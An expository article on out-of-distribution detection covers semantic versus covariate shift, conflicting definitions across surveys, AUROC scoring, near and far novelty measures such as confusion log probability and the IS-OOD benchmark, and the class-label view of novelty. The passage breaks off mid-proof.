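# Semantic Novelty, Covariate Shift and the Choice of Nuisance Variables

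## Novelty detection and the kinds of distribution shift

Novelty detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning system's training data. A food classifier should reject a selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a self-driving car should hand control to its driver when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data. Both examples come from the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, which treats five related problems, including anomaly detection and open-set recognition, as versions of a single task that it calls generalized out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input counts as in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data or, under another definition, if it belongs to one of the same classes. A familiar object in unfamiliar conditions can therefore be OOD under the first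 definition and ID under the second.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes a detector as a function s, which assigns each image x a single number, and a threshold τ. The detector passes the image as ID if s(x) is at least τ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers reverse the scale so that high numbers mean novelty, but the procedure is the same. Changing τ changes how many images the detector flags, but their ranking depends only on s.

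### Four photographs

Suppose that a classifier has learned to tell dogs from cats, and that all its training photographs show the animals in daylight. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, imagine a dog-and-cat classifier that suddenly meets a fox. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a vision model that learned from daytime images and then goes to work at night. Together the two examples make four kinds of photograph. (Cats would fill the same cells as dogs.)

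| | Dog, a training class | Fox, absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, as in training | Daylight dog: nothing has changed | Daylight fox: only the class is new |
| Night | Night dog: only the light is new | Night fox: both are new |

A change from dog to fox is a semantic shift, because it changes what the input is an instance of. A change from day to night is a covariate shift, which alters the inputs but not their correct labels, since a dog at night is still a dog. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature.) Anyone who wants the detector to ignore lighting is treating it as a nuisance variable, a feature whose variation should not affect the score. Which features are nuisances depends on the task. If the classifier had to tell day from night, lighting would be the relevant feature and species would be a nuisance variable.

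Of the four, the daylight dog should not raise an alarm. The daylight fox should, on most accounts, because the classifier can only answer "dog" or "cat" and both answers are wrong. The same reasoning applies to the night fox, but it is harder to catch in practice because nightfall darkens the dog images too. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies streams in which "covariate-shifted ID" and "covariate-shifted OOD" images arrive mixed together.

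Researchers disagree about the night dog. *COOkeD* (2025) counts it as ID because the classifier should be able to classify it. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to semantic shift and robust to covariate shift. The full-spectrum OOD detection benchmark, on which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results, follows the same policy. Covariate-shifted images of known classes count as ID, and a detector that flags them scores lower.

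"Ought to be able to" is a vague standard. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that some covariate shifts make the classification task itself ill-posed, even though the list of classes has not changed. A photograph too dark for anyone to make out the animal would be one such case, and there an alarm seems better than a guess. The paper places covariate shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that invalidates the task, and acknowledges that no agreed boundary exists. In some applications the policy is reversed. A factory inspector looks at objects that are all of the right kind and wants to find the one whose surface looks different. The survey by Yang and colleagues calls this sensory anomaly detection, and its only target is covariate shift.

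Whether a detector can ignore the light depends on its representation, the features it uses to encode and compare images. Compared pixel by pixel, an image of a dog at night is far from every image of a dog in daylight, perhaps farther than an image of a fox in daylight is. If the features record the shape of the ears and muzzle, the night dog may well be closer than the fox. A representation that did not change with the light at all would be invariant to it, and a detector that used only that representation could not single out the night dog, whatever value the engineer chose for τ.

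### Covariate shift in statistics and in vision

The term "covariate shift" comes from a different problem, that of fitting a statistical model when the covariates in the sample follow a different distribution from those in the whole population, as happens in sample surveys. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, weighted each observation by the density of its covariate in the population divided by its density in the sample. Suppose dusk photographs make up 10% of the training set and 40% of the photographs the classifier will be used on. Each dusk photograph then gets a weight of 40/10 = 4, and each of the others a weight of 60/90, or about 0.67. Shimodaira showed that, with enough data, this weighting is optimal when the model is misspecified, meaning that it cannot express the true relation between input and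 output. When the model is correctly specified, unweighted fitting does best.

Most later authors define covariate shift as a change between training and test in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. This usage was still unsettled in 2012, when Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues collected the definitions then in circulation in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and found that they contradicted one another. Under one of them, covariate shift occurred when P(y|x) changed. Their example of the standard sense has a single numerical input. In training, the inputs form two clusters centred on −2 and 2. At test, the clusters are centred on −1 and 1, closer to the boundary between the two classes, but the curve that links input to label does not change.

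Moreno-Torres and colleagues also limited the term "covariate shift" to problems in which the inputs cause the label, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraud. They did not apply it to problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. An animal's species causes its appearance in a photograph, so the night dog would not be a case of covariate shift under their rule. Vision researchers have ignored this restriction.

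Shimodaira's remedy can work for dusk but not for night if no training photograph shows an animal at night, because the ratio then has a zero in its denominator and no photograph can receive the extra weight. The formula also compares P(y|x) in training with P(y|x) at test, but the training distribution does not determine P(y|x) for inputs that never occur in it, so the comparison needs a labelling rule from another source.

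When photographs of the daylight fox begin to arrive, P(x) changes. If "fox" was always the correct label for such photographs, P(y|x) does not change, so the fox is also a covariate shift by the statistical definition. The survey by Yang and colleagues notes that a shift in P(y) "naturally triggers" one in P(x), since a new class brings new images. A change in P(x) therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish the fox from the night dog.

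Vision papers avoid the problem by using "covariate shift" more narrowly. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues restrict it to examples from the training classes and reserve "semantic shift" for test classes that do not overlap with the training classes. *COOkeD* likewise describes covariate shift as known classes appearing with different lighting, style or quality. This definition depends on a list of classes, but papers often print the statistical formula, which depends on probabilities, beside it as though the two were equivalent.

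### Where the surveys of 2025 conflict

Three reviews from 2025 give formal definitions that do not match: one by Tamang and colleagues, one by Hodge and colleagues, and *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, by Li, Kang and colleagues.

| Survey | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Tamang and colleagues | P(x) changes; P(y given x) stays | P(y given x) changes, whether or not P(x) does |
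| Li and colleagues | Only P(x) changes | P(y) changes, and P(x) with it |
| Hodge and colleagues | P(x) changes; P(y given x) stays | Either P(y) changes and P(x given y) stays, or P(y given x) changes and P(x) stays |

Suppose that no foxes appear and the lighting stays the same, but dogs go from half of the photographs in training to nine in ten at deployment. P(y) has changed, so this is a semantic shift under Li and colleagues' definition. It also fits Hodge and colleagues' formula for semantic shift, although they illustrate that formula with a new class. Under Tamang and colleagues' definitions, the type of shift depends on whether every photograph is clear enough to determine its label. If so, P(y|x) is unchanged and the shift is covariate. If some photographs are too blurred, P(y|x) changes and the shift is semantic. For example, a blurred image that dogs and cats produce equally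 often had a 0.5 probability of being a dog in training and has a 0.9 probability at deployment. There is no new class for a detector to find in either case.

Relabelling is another point of conflict. Suppose a curator moves dingoes from the class "dog" into a class of their own, and the photographs stay the same. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift, one of their two kinds of semantic shift, and they define concept shift by P(x) not changing. Li and colleagues hold that changes in the labels also alter P(x), which is false here.

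Even surveys can misclassify their examples. Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. But a reading of 30 is below freezing in Fahrenheit and hot in Celsius. If the label is "ice on the road", the correct label for the same recorded input changes, so P(y|x) changes too, whereas under covariate shift it stays fixed.

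Similar problems with definitions appear in papers from different years. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) with P(x) unchanged. Taken literally, this definition excludes the new classes on which they test their detectors. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as a change in P(y) and covariate shift as a change in P(x) with P(y|x) fixed, so the surplus of clearly photographed dogs satisfies both definitions. The researchers presumably all have much the same pictures in mind. Their usage is consistent because they share a list of classes, which the probabilities describe only loosely.

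The disagreement extends to the meaning of "OOD". Tamang and colleagues call test data OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels has changed. By that definition the night dog is OOD, and a good model should classify it anyway, whereas *COOkeD* calls the same photograph ID.

### How researchers score a detector

Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they compute a novelty score from the outputs or internal features of a trained classifier without changing its weights. Others change the training itself, for example by including stand-in outliers or adding an "unknown" class. The simplest post-hoc score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2017. A classifier computes one raw number per class, and the softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their sum, so that the results add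 up to 1. If a classifier trained on dogs and cats gives a fox photograph 2.0 for "dog" and 1.6 for "cat", the softmax probabilities are about 0.60 and 0.40, and the MSP is 0.60. A clear daylight photograph of a dog might reach 0.99. A low MSP counts as a sign of novelty. However, the softmax function divides all the probability between dog and cat and leaves none for "neither", so a fox that looks enough like a dog can also reach 0.99.

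Researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD item gets a higher novelty score than a random ID item. For example, with 1 minus the MSP as the novelty score, three ID photographs might score 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30, and two photographs of foxes 0.20 and 0.40. The fox at 0.40 scores higher than all three ID photographs, and the fox at 0.20 scores higher than two of them. The fox scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

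But suppose the ID photograph with the score of 0.30 was a night dog. Someone who regards night dogs as OOD would move it to the OOD group, leaving two ID photographs and three OOD ones. That again makes six pairs, and the detector now ranks all six correctly. The AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1 even though the scores are the same.

Real benchmarks involve the same choice. Lee and colleagues applied fifteen kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, to both known and unknown classes, and still counted the corrupted images of known classes as ID. On their ImageNet-based test, the AUROC of detectors that rely on stored statistics of the training data dropped to around 0.5. However, the features still contained information that distinguished known from unknown classes. When the researchers averaged the features of all the known images and of all the unknown ones, and scored each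 image by its position between the two averages, the AUROC stayed high with or without corruption. A deployed detector cannot use this method because it needs the average for the unknown images, and nobody knows in advance which unknown classes will appear.

### What decides which differences matter

An AUROC therefore measures how well a detector agrees with a sorting that somebody has already made. But why should a detector react to the species and ignore the light? The literature contains five criteria for what makes one sorting right, or at least better than another. The first is the training labels. The fox is then novel and the night dog is not, because the classifier learned the classes "dog" and "cat" regardless of the time of day. The second is the data distribution. A photograph is then novel if the source of the training data would rarely or never produce it, and this includes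 night dogs. The third is causal structure, so the detector should react to changes in whatever makes an animal a dog or a cat and ignore changes in conditions, such as the light, that play no part in it. The fourth is the model's errors, so the detector should flag the photographs that this particular classifier gets wrong, which may include one night dog but not another. The fifth is the operator's purposes, so a fox can be a discovery to somebody who surveys wildlife but of no interest to somebody who only wants to know whether an animal is in the garden.

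## How near and far novelty are defined and measured

Researchers also classify novel inputs by how closely they resemble the training data, calling them near OOD if they resemble it closely and far OOD if they hardly resemble it at all. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel et al., 2020) gives the example of a medical system, for which a patient with an atypical combination of diseases is near OOD and the output of a broken sensor is far OOD. The system will encounter such patients more often than broken sensors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) scores each detector separately on near and far novelty, and *RankOOD* (2025) reports its results for the two in separate tables.

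The standard examples come from three collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes, including leopards, oak trees and buses. SVHN consists of house numbers photographed from the street. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 is the usual near test and SVHN the usual far one. Few people would dispute that order, but they give different reasons for it. CIFAR-100 might be nearer because its classes are closer in meaning to those of CIFAR-10, because classifiers more easily confuse its images with those of CIFAR-10, because its images look more like CIFAR-10's, or because SVHN differs in style as well as content.

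### Four meanings of "near"

Closeness of meaning is a matter of class labels, and measuring it requires a taxonomy. ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR, takes its classes from the lexical database WordNet, which lists both dogs and foxes directly under "canine". A researcher can therefore count the steps from one class to another. CIFAR, which supplies the field's standard near pair, has no explicit taxonomy, and for that reason Wang and colleagues consider it poorly suited to defining semantic shift. A taxonomy also contains no information about the images, so a photograph of a fox and a woodcut of a fox are equally far from "dog".

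Winkens and colleagues measured confusion instead. They rejected two older measures. One, the openness score, compares only the number of classes in training and test, and the other compares images pixel by pixel, which can identify only near-duplicates. Their replacement is the confusion log probability (CLP). They train an ensemble of five classifiers on both datasets at once, with the classes of both as possible answers, and then record how much probability the ensemble gives to ID classes when it sees new images from the OOD set:

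CLP(D) = log( (1/n) · Σₓ Σₖ cₖ(x) )

Here D is a set of n OOD test images, x runs over those images, k runs over the ID classes, and cₖ(x) is the probability of class k for image x, averaged over the ensemble. A higher CLP means that the test set is nearer to the ID classes. Suppose the ID classes are dogs and cats, and the ensemble has also learned foxes and buses. If two fox photographs have combined dog-or-cat probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, the mean is 0.20 and the CLP is log 0.20, or about −1.6. Two bus photographs with probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 have a CLP of about −6.2.

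With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Winkens and colleagues found a CLP of −1.93 for leopards and −5.34 for oak trees. If the logarithm is natural, the ensemble gave leopards a probability of about 15% of belonging to a CIFAR-10 class, and oak trees about 0.5%. CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs but nothing like a tree. Grouping images by CLP also showed where their method, contrastive training, helped most. This method trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one image and different features to different images. It raised the AUROC by 0.18 for images with a CLP between −5 and 0, the largest gain in any CLP range. Without contrastive training, the detector did worse than chance on the classes most similar to CIFAR-10, which a single average over CIFAR-100 would have hidden.

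Computing a CLP requires labelled examples of the novelty in question, so it works for grading a benchmark but not a live input. The measure is also asymmetric because only the OOD images enter the formula, so the same two datasets can be near in one direction and a mixture of near and far in the other. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) adopted the CLP in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* and got the opposite result for the two CIFAR sets.

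| ID set, then OOD set | CLP range in Winkens and colleagues | CLP range in Keshtmand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8: near and far | −4.80 to −3.53: near |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6: near | −7.74 to −4.94: near and far |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6: far | −7.25 to −6.27: far |

The reversal probably comes from a change in the calculation. Winkens and colleagues add up the probabilities of all ID classes, compute one CLP for each OOD class, and report the lowest and highest. Keshtmand and colleagues compute one CLP for each ID class, over all the OOD images together, and report the lowest and highest. In both papers, the range taken over a hundred classes is the wider one. Dividing the same total probability among a hundred ID classes also lowers each logarithm by about 4.6, compared with 2.3 for ten classes. Keshtmand and colleagues drew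 the line between near and far at −6.5, which they say they chose by hand. The range for CIFAR-10 and SVHN straddles that line, so the pair is both near and far by their rule, but they call it far.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that "near" and "far" were being used to describe how difficult a test was, without a model-agnostic way to measure them. They classified images by whether they resemble the training data in appearance and in meaning. Near images look similar but differ in meaning, far images differ in both, and "shifted" images look different but have the same meaning. Of the four photographs of dogs and foxes, the daylight fox is near, the night fox is far and the night dog is shifted.

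To generate near and shifted images, Mukhoti and colleagues measured similarity in appearance and in meaning separately. They measured similarity in appearance by comparing the internal activations that two images produce in a pre-trained network. They measured difference in meaning by the disagreement within an ensemble of classifiers, calculated as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. If one classifier confidently predicts "dog" and another predicts "cat" with equal confidence, the averaged prediction is uncertain although each separate prediction is confident, so the image counts as different in meaning. But if every classifier confidently classifies a fox as a dog, the disagreement is close to zero and the fox counts as similar in meaning to the training data. Both measures still depend on particular models, so the method only partly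 addresses the objection that prompted it. The detectors they tested did consistently worse on the generated images than on standard benchmarks, which suggests that the standard pairs are easy.

*COOkeD* defines a near set as one that differs from the ID data only by semantic shift, and a far set as one that also has a substantial covariate shift. Taken literally, this makes a bus photographed in daylight as near to the dog-and-cat training set as a fox photographed in daylight, since neither brings any covariate shift. The captions in *FlowCon* (2024) reverse these definitions, using "far" for sets with semantic shift alone and "near" for sets with both shifts.

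### Pairs that change places

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, are near under one definition and far under another. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count FashionMNIST as near to MNIST because the two have a similar background style. Keshtmand and colleagues obtained a CLP range of −7.26 to −7.15 for the same pair, well within what they count as far. Both judgements are reasonable, since both sets are greyscale but a classifier is unlikely to mistake clothing for digits. Keshtmand and colleagues also found that a detector built on an ordinary classifier's features distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.988, as one would expect if they were far apart.

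The full-spectrum benchmark has a second case of this kind, in which a classifier is trained on CIFAR-10. It lists CIFAR-100 as near and CIFAR-100-C, a corrupted copy of CIFAR-100, as far. Both have the same classes, so a definition based on labels could not distinguish them. In the benchmark's X-ray test, where the classifier looks for COVID-19 in chest images, the near sets are other medical images, namely bone X-rays and CT scans. The far sets are digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, which differ drastically in both appearance and concept.

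Measuring how hard novelty is to detect cannot settle these disagreements, because whether near or far novelty is harder can change with the ID set and the detector. Near novelty is usually expected to be harder. By 2022 the best detector that Mukhoti and colleagues cite, a large vision transformer, fit this pattern, with an AUROC of about 0.96 with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, and over 0.995 with CIFAR-10 and SVHN in those roles. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the MSP baseline also fit it with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, scoring 0.880 on near sets and 0.907 on far ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, the order reversed, with 0.803 on near sets and 0.778 on far ones. OpenMax, an older method, kept the usual order on CIFAR-100, with 0.764 for near and 0.795 for far.

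The far sets for CIFAR-100 include MNIST. In Keshtmand and colleagues' experiments with a network trained on CIFAR-100, one detector scored 0.726 on CIFAR-10 and 0.646 on MNIST, so handwritten digits were harder to reject than photographs of animals and vehicles. *COOkeD* concludes that the difficulty of an OOD set depends on the model. Classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, were generally better at detecting far novelty, whereas an ordinary classifier could be strong on near novelty. Datasets can therefore be ranked by difficulty only for a given model and detector.

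### The sorites argument

Even the standard pair, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, is described inconsistently. Winkens and colleagues call the classes mutually exclusive, while *FlowCon* calls the pair a mixture of near and far because the two sets share classes. Winkens and colleagues' detector made some of its worst mistakes on pickup trucks, a CIFAR-100 class, which it mistook for CIFAR-10's trucks and automobiles. It is unclear whether a pickup truck should count as novel to a classifier trained on trucks.

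Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that such questions have no precise answer. They compare them to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, nobody can name the exact amount of difference at which an image becomes OOD. Long and colleagues propose that researchers measure the amount of difference instead of arguing about whether an image is OOD.

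Long and colleagues support the argument with images that benchmarks count as OOD because of their labels. "African bush elephant" is a different label from "African elephant", and "food" is different from "corn". Another image is labelled "athlete", but the athlete is wearing a T-shirt, a class the classifier knows. Other researchers have removed such images by hand, which Long and colleagues consider laborious and likely to introduce the remover's bias.

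The elephants and the corn fit the paradox better than the athlete does. The athlete's photograph plainly contains a T-shirt that its label omits, so a more complete label would solve the problem without any theory of vagueness. The comparison with sand is also limited, because people who disagree about heaps can still agree on how to count grains, but there is no agreed unit for the difference between two images. Measuring the degree of novelty lets researchers postpone choosing a boundary while they study detectors, provided they can agree on what to measure, but an engineer who deploys a detector must still choose a threshold.

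### How IS-OOD measures degree

Long and colleagues built the Incremental Shift OOD (IS-OOD) benchmark to measure semantic and covariate shift separately. The ID set is ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, and the test images come from ImageNet-21K, which has many more. Large image collections rarely have labels for style or lighting, so the researchers began with text, which is easy to edit. CLIP converts text and images into lists of numbers, called features, and gives a caption features similar to those of the images it describes.

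For each training step, the researchers combined an ImageNet-21K label with a description of style or image quality to make a standard text. They then made two variants, one with a different object and one with a different description. For instance, the standard text might be "a photo of a dog", the first variant "a photo of a fox" and the second "a sketch of a dog". The CLIP features of all three pass through a matrix W, and the method designates the first half of the resulting numbers as semantic and the second half as covariate. Two triplet losses, so called because each compares three items, train the matrix:

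L_sem = dist(standard, new style) − dist(standard, new object) + α, measured in the semantic half

L_cov = dist(standard, new object) − dist(standard, new style) + α, measured in the covariate half

The distance is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two feature vectors, and α is a fixed margin. Training lowers both losses. In the semantic half, the photo and sketch of the dog move together, while the dog and the fox move apart. In the covariate half, the two photos move together and the sketch moves away. A third loss, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the features, so the two halves together retain everything that CLIP encoded.

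The researchers then applied the same matrix to images, relying on CLIP's alignment of images with text, which they acknowledge is imperfect. As a check, they classified ImageNet-1K images using each half separately. Accuracy was 70.11% with the full CLIP features, 67.49% with the semantic half and 7.31% with the covariate half. Long and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that the covariate half contains very little semantic information. However, random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the covariate half still contains some information about the classes.

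The semantic shift of a test image is its distance, in the semantic half, from the nearest ID image. Its covariate shift is the same distance in the covariate half. Both distances are actually measured to the tenth-nearest image, to reduce noise. The nearest image can differ between the two halves, so if the training set contained photographs of dogs and sketches of cats, a sketch of a dog could score low on both measures even though the combination was new.

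Long and colleagues divided each shift into eight levels and sorted about 11.6 million images into the resulting grid of 64 cells. The fullest cell has 840,241 images, the cell with the largest semantic and smallest covariate shift has 898, and the opposite corner has none. In ImageNet-21K, images of unfamiliar things also tend to look unfamiliar. The researchers left out the sparsest cells and warn that this correlation could distort the evaluation of detectors that are sensitive to covariate shift.

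To fill the gaps, they used an image generator to make a second test set, Syn-IS. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as "iphone photographic", "stained glass" and "papercut collage", and generated 5,000 images for every cell.

### What the grid showed

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on the same ImageNet-1K classifier. For most of them, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points between the smallest and the largest semantic shift, and they report that it changed little with covariate shift. They also fitted a straight line to each detector's AUROCs, and the table gives the slope for five detectors in AUROC points per level. KNN scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images in the classifier's features, and MDS by its distance from the class averages, adjusted for their spread. GradNorm uses the classifier's gradients, and RankFeat removes the dominant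 component of the features before computing a score.

| Detector | Semantic, ImageNet-21K | Covariate, ImageNet-21K | Semantic, Syn-IS | Covariate, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| MDS | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

Eight levels make seven steps, so MSP's semantic slope of 5.59 corresponds to a rise of about 39 points over the full range. Its covariate slope corresponds to a fall of about 14 points, which is small compared with the semantic effect but would be a serious loss in practice. On these real images, changes of style and quality mostly made new objects harder to detect. Long and colleagues attribute this to such changes interfering with the classifier's extraction of semantic features.

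GradNorm and RankFeat barely responded to semantic shift on ImageNet-21K. The researchers suggest that the two methods may rely on low-level features that CLIP cannot extract. If so, the results show only that the methods respond weakly to semantic shift as measured with CLIP.

On the generated images, by contrast, the slope for covariate shift was positive for five of the eight detectors, including MSP, KNN and MDS, so these detectors treated an image as OOD more readily as its style became stranger. For MDS, style had a slightly larger effect than content. Long and colleagues infer that a style such as papercut is so pronounced that the models treat the style itself as OOD content. Generated images also contain traces of the generator, which detectors can pick out even at low levels of semantic shift. This may explain why most semantic slopes are smaller on Syn-IS. The traces cannot easily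 explain the rise with style, since every image in Syn-IS is generated, unless the extreme styles contain more of them. The ImageNet-OOD experiments of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky point to covariate shift as the stronger influence on detectors, a conflict that a later section examines.

### Where choice enters the measurement

IS-OOD replaces the yes-or-no question with two numbers, but both depend on the list of texts used to train the matrix. Long and colleagues noticed that ImageNet-21K has labels such as "beach" and "snow", which other datasets might treat as background. They counted everything with an ImageNet-21K label as semantic and limited the covariates to styles, image augmentations and lighting changes. Under that rule, a snowy background adds to an image's semantic shift if the ID images contain little snow. If "in the snow" were moved to the list of covariates, training would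 push it into the other half of the features, and the same photograph of a dog in the snow could move to a different cell of the grid. Long and colleagues invite others to modify the list to suit their needs.

The distances in the grid also depend on how CLIP represents the images. Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" that can judge both shifts fairly, on the assumption that its training exposed it to all the kinds of data in the benchmark. Using CLIP keeps the measurements independent of the classifier under test. Splitting the features into equal halves is another choice made in advance, since nothing in the images requires semantic and covariate content to take up the same number of dimensions.

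The researchers also set the standard for a good detector, assuming that its scores should rise steeply with semantic shift and vary little with covariate shift. A factory inspector would want the reverse and could use the same grid to choose a different detector. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024), Long, Zhang and colleagues went on to call the existing definition of semantic shift vague, and found that the choice of OOD setting affected results more than the choice of detection method.

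## The view that the training labels decide what is new

Under the simplest of the five criteria, an input is new only if its correct label is not among the training classes, however odd the input looks. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) formally defines the task this way, requiring the detector to find only the data that "do not belong to any known class".

### The argument from the task

Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued for this view in detail in *Detecting semantic anomalies*. At the time, researchers usually trained a classifier on one dataset and used other datasets as the novel inputs. Ahmed and Courville objected that datasets differ in ways that have little to do with content, such as how people collected and selected the images, so a detector could do well just by recognising the dataset. One standard test treated Tiny ImageNet as novel to a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, although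 both contain dogs, cats, frogs and birds.

They argued that a deployed classifier should cope with a new camera or compression format, and should raise an alarm only when there is a change in what it is supposed to recognise. What it is supposed to recognise depends on the task. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes but not for one that recognises objects. They considered OOD detection too broad to be meaningful unless the task is specified. In their examples, the correct label is not among the training labels. A naturalist uploads a photograph of an undiscovered species, a diagnostic tool is used on a patient with a disease absent from its training data, or a self-driving car encounters a vehicle that moves in an unfamiliar way.

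Yang and colleagues defended the full-spectrum benchmark by arguing that researchers already want classifiers to generalise beyond their training data, and that counting the night dog as OOD contradicts that aim.

Open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, uses the same criterion. The survey by Yang and colleagues explains that the field calls the training classes "known known classes" and test classes that match none of them "unknown unknown classes". The system must classify images of the known classes and detect images of the unknown ones. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) measures how open such a problem is with a formula that uses only the numbers of classes. Computing it doesn't require running a model, whereas the confusion log probability requires five trained classifiers and the IS-OOD grid requires CLIP. However, the 2018 survey's definition of the task doesn't depend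 on classes alone. It also requires the system to limit its "open space risk", the risk of giving a known label to inputs far from the training data, and a list of classes doesn't determine what distance counts as far.

### Leaving one class out

A class list also makes the view easy to test. Ahmed and Courville recommended training one classifier for each class, with that class left out of the training data, and then checking whether the detector flags images of the missing class. All the images come from one dataset, so the detector can rely much less on differences in how they were collected.

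They scored detectors by average precision. The detector ranks all test images from most to least novel. For each truly novel image, they calculated the share of novel images among those ranked at or above it, and the score is the average of these shares. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of novel images in the whole test set. The table gives results for the MSP baseline, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 and on five groups of similar ImageNet classes.

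| Classes | Random order | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10.0 | 34.9 |
| Hounds (12) | 8.3 | 23.9 |
| Cars (10) | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Snakes (9) | 11.1 | 18.6 |
| Spiders (6) | 16.7 | 21.2 |
| Fungi (6) | 16.7 | 42.6 |

When spiders were the missing class, detection was thus barely better than chance. Within CIFAR-10, the score was 49.1 for deer and 14.1 for automobiles, presumably because the classifier could mistake automobiles for trucks.

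The scores also changed when the class list stayed the same. When Ahmed and Courville trained the CIFAR-10 classifiers to predict an image's rotation as well as its class, the average rose from 34.9 to 40.2. The list determines which answers are correct, but a network can use different features to reach them. Ahmed and Courville imagine a dataset in which only one kind of animal has fur. A classifier could identify that animal by its fur alone, score well on every known class, and then mistake a furry animal with a quite different shape for the one it knows.

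In *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), Vaze, Han and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones. Ahmed and Courville had found no such correlation when they compared different missing classes rather than different models. They also warned that a change in training could improve accuracy but worsen detection. In the experiment they cited as evidence, masking part of each training image raised accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% and lowered average precision from 34.9 to 34.4. That fall is smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so it does little to support the warning.

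Vaze and colleagues also built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to isolate new classes from low-level changes in the images. *SmoothOperator* (2026) uses the benchmark's collections of birds, aircraft and cars, in which the unknown classes are other kinds of bird, aircraft and car.

### The Semantic Space

These tests measure how often a detector finds a new class. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic or Covariate?*, asked which differences a classifier can register at all, given the labels it learned from. (The paper is the first version of *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*.)

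They treat each input as a list of d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional space X. The inputs of class i follow a Gaussian distribution N(μᵢ, I), a round cloud of points with its centre at μᵢ. The identity covariance matrix I means that the cloud has the same spread in every direction and that no two features are correlated. With k classes, the Semantic Space is

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, μ₂ − μ₃, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

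The space S contains every direction formed by adding multiples of the differences between class centres. The Covariate Space C is what remains, so X = S ⊕ C. Every point therefore splits in exactly one way into a part in S and a part in C. The centres of all the training classes have the same part in C.

The classifier is linear. It multiplies the input by a weight matrix W and applies softmax. The theorem is about two groups of inputs, drawn from N(a, I) and N(b, I). If the centres a and b have the same part in S, the trained classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both groups, however far apart the centres are in C. So if a new class has the same part in S as a training class, no detector that relies on the classifier's outputs can distinguish the two.

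The proof begins by rotating the axes so that some lie in S and the rest in C, which does not affect training. On an axis in C, an input's value carries no information about its class. The gradient of the training loss for the weight Wᵢⱼ, which connects feature j to class i, then reduces to

Cov(pᵢ, xⱼ) + λWᵢⱼ

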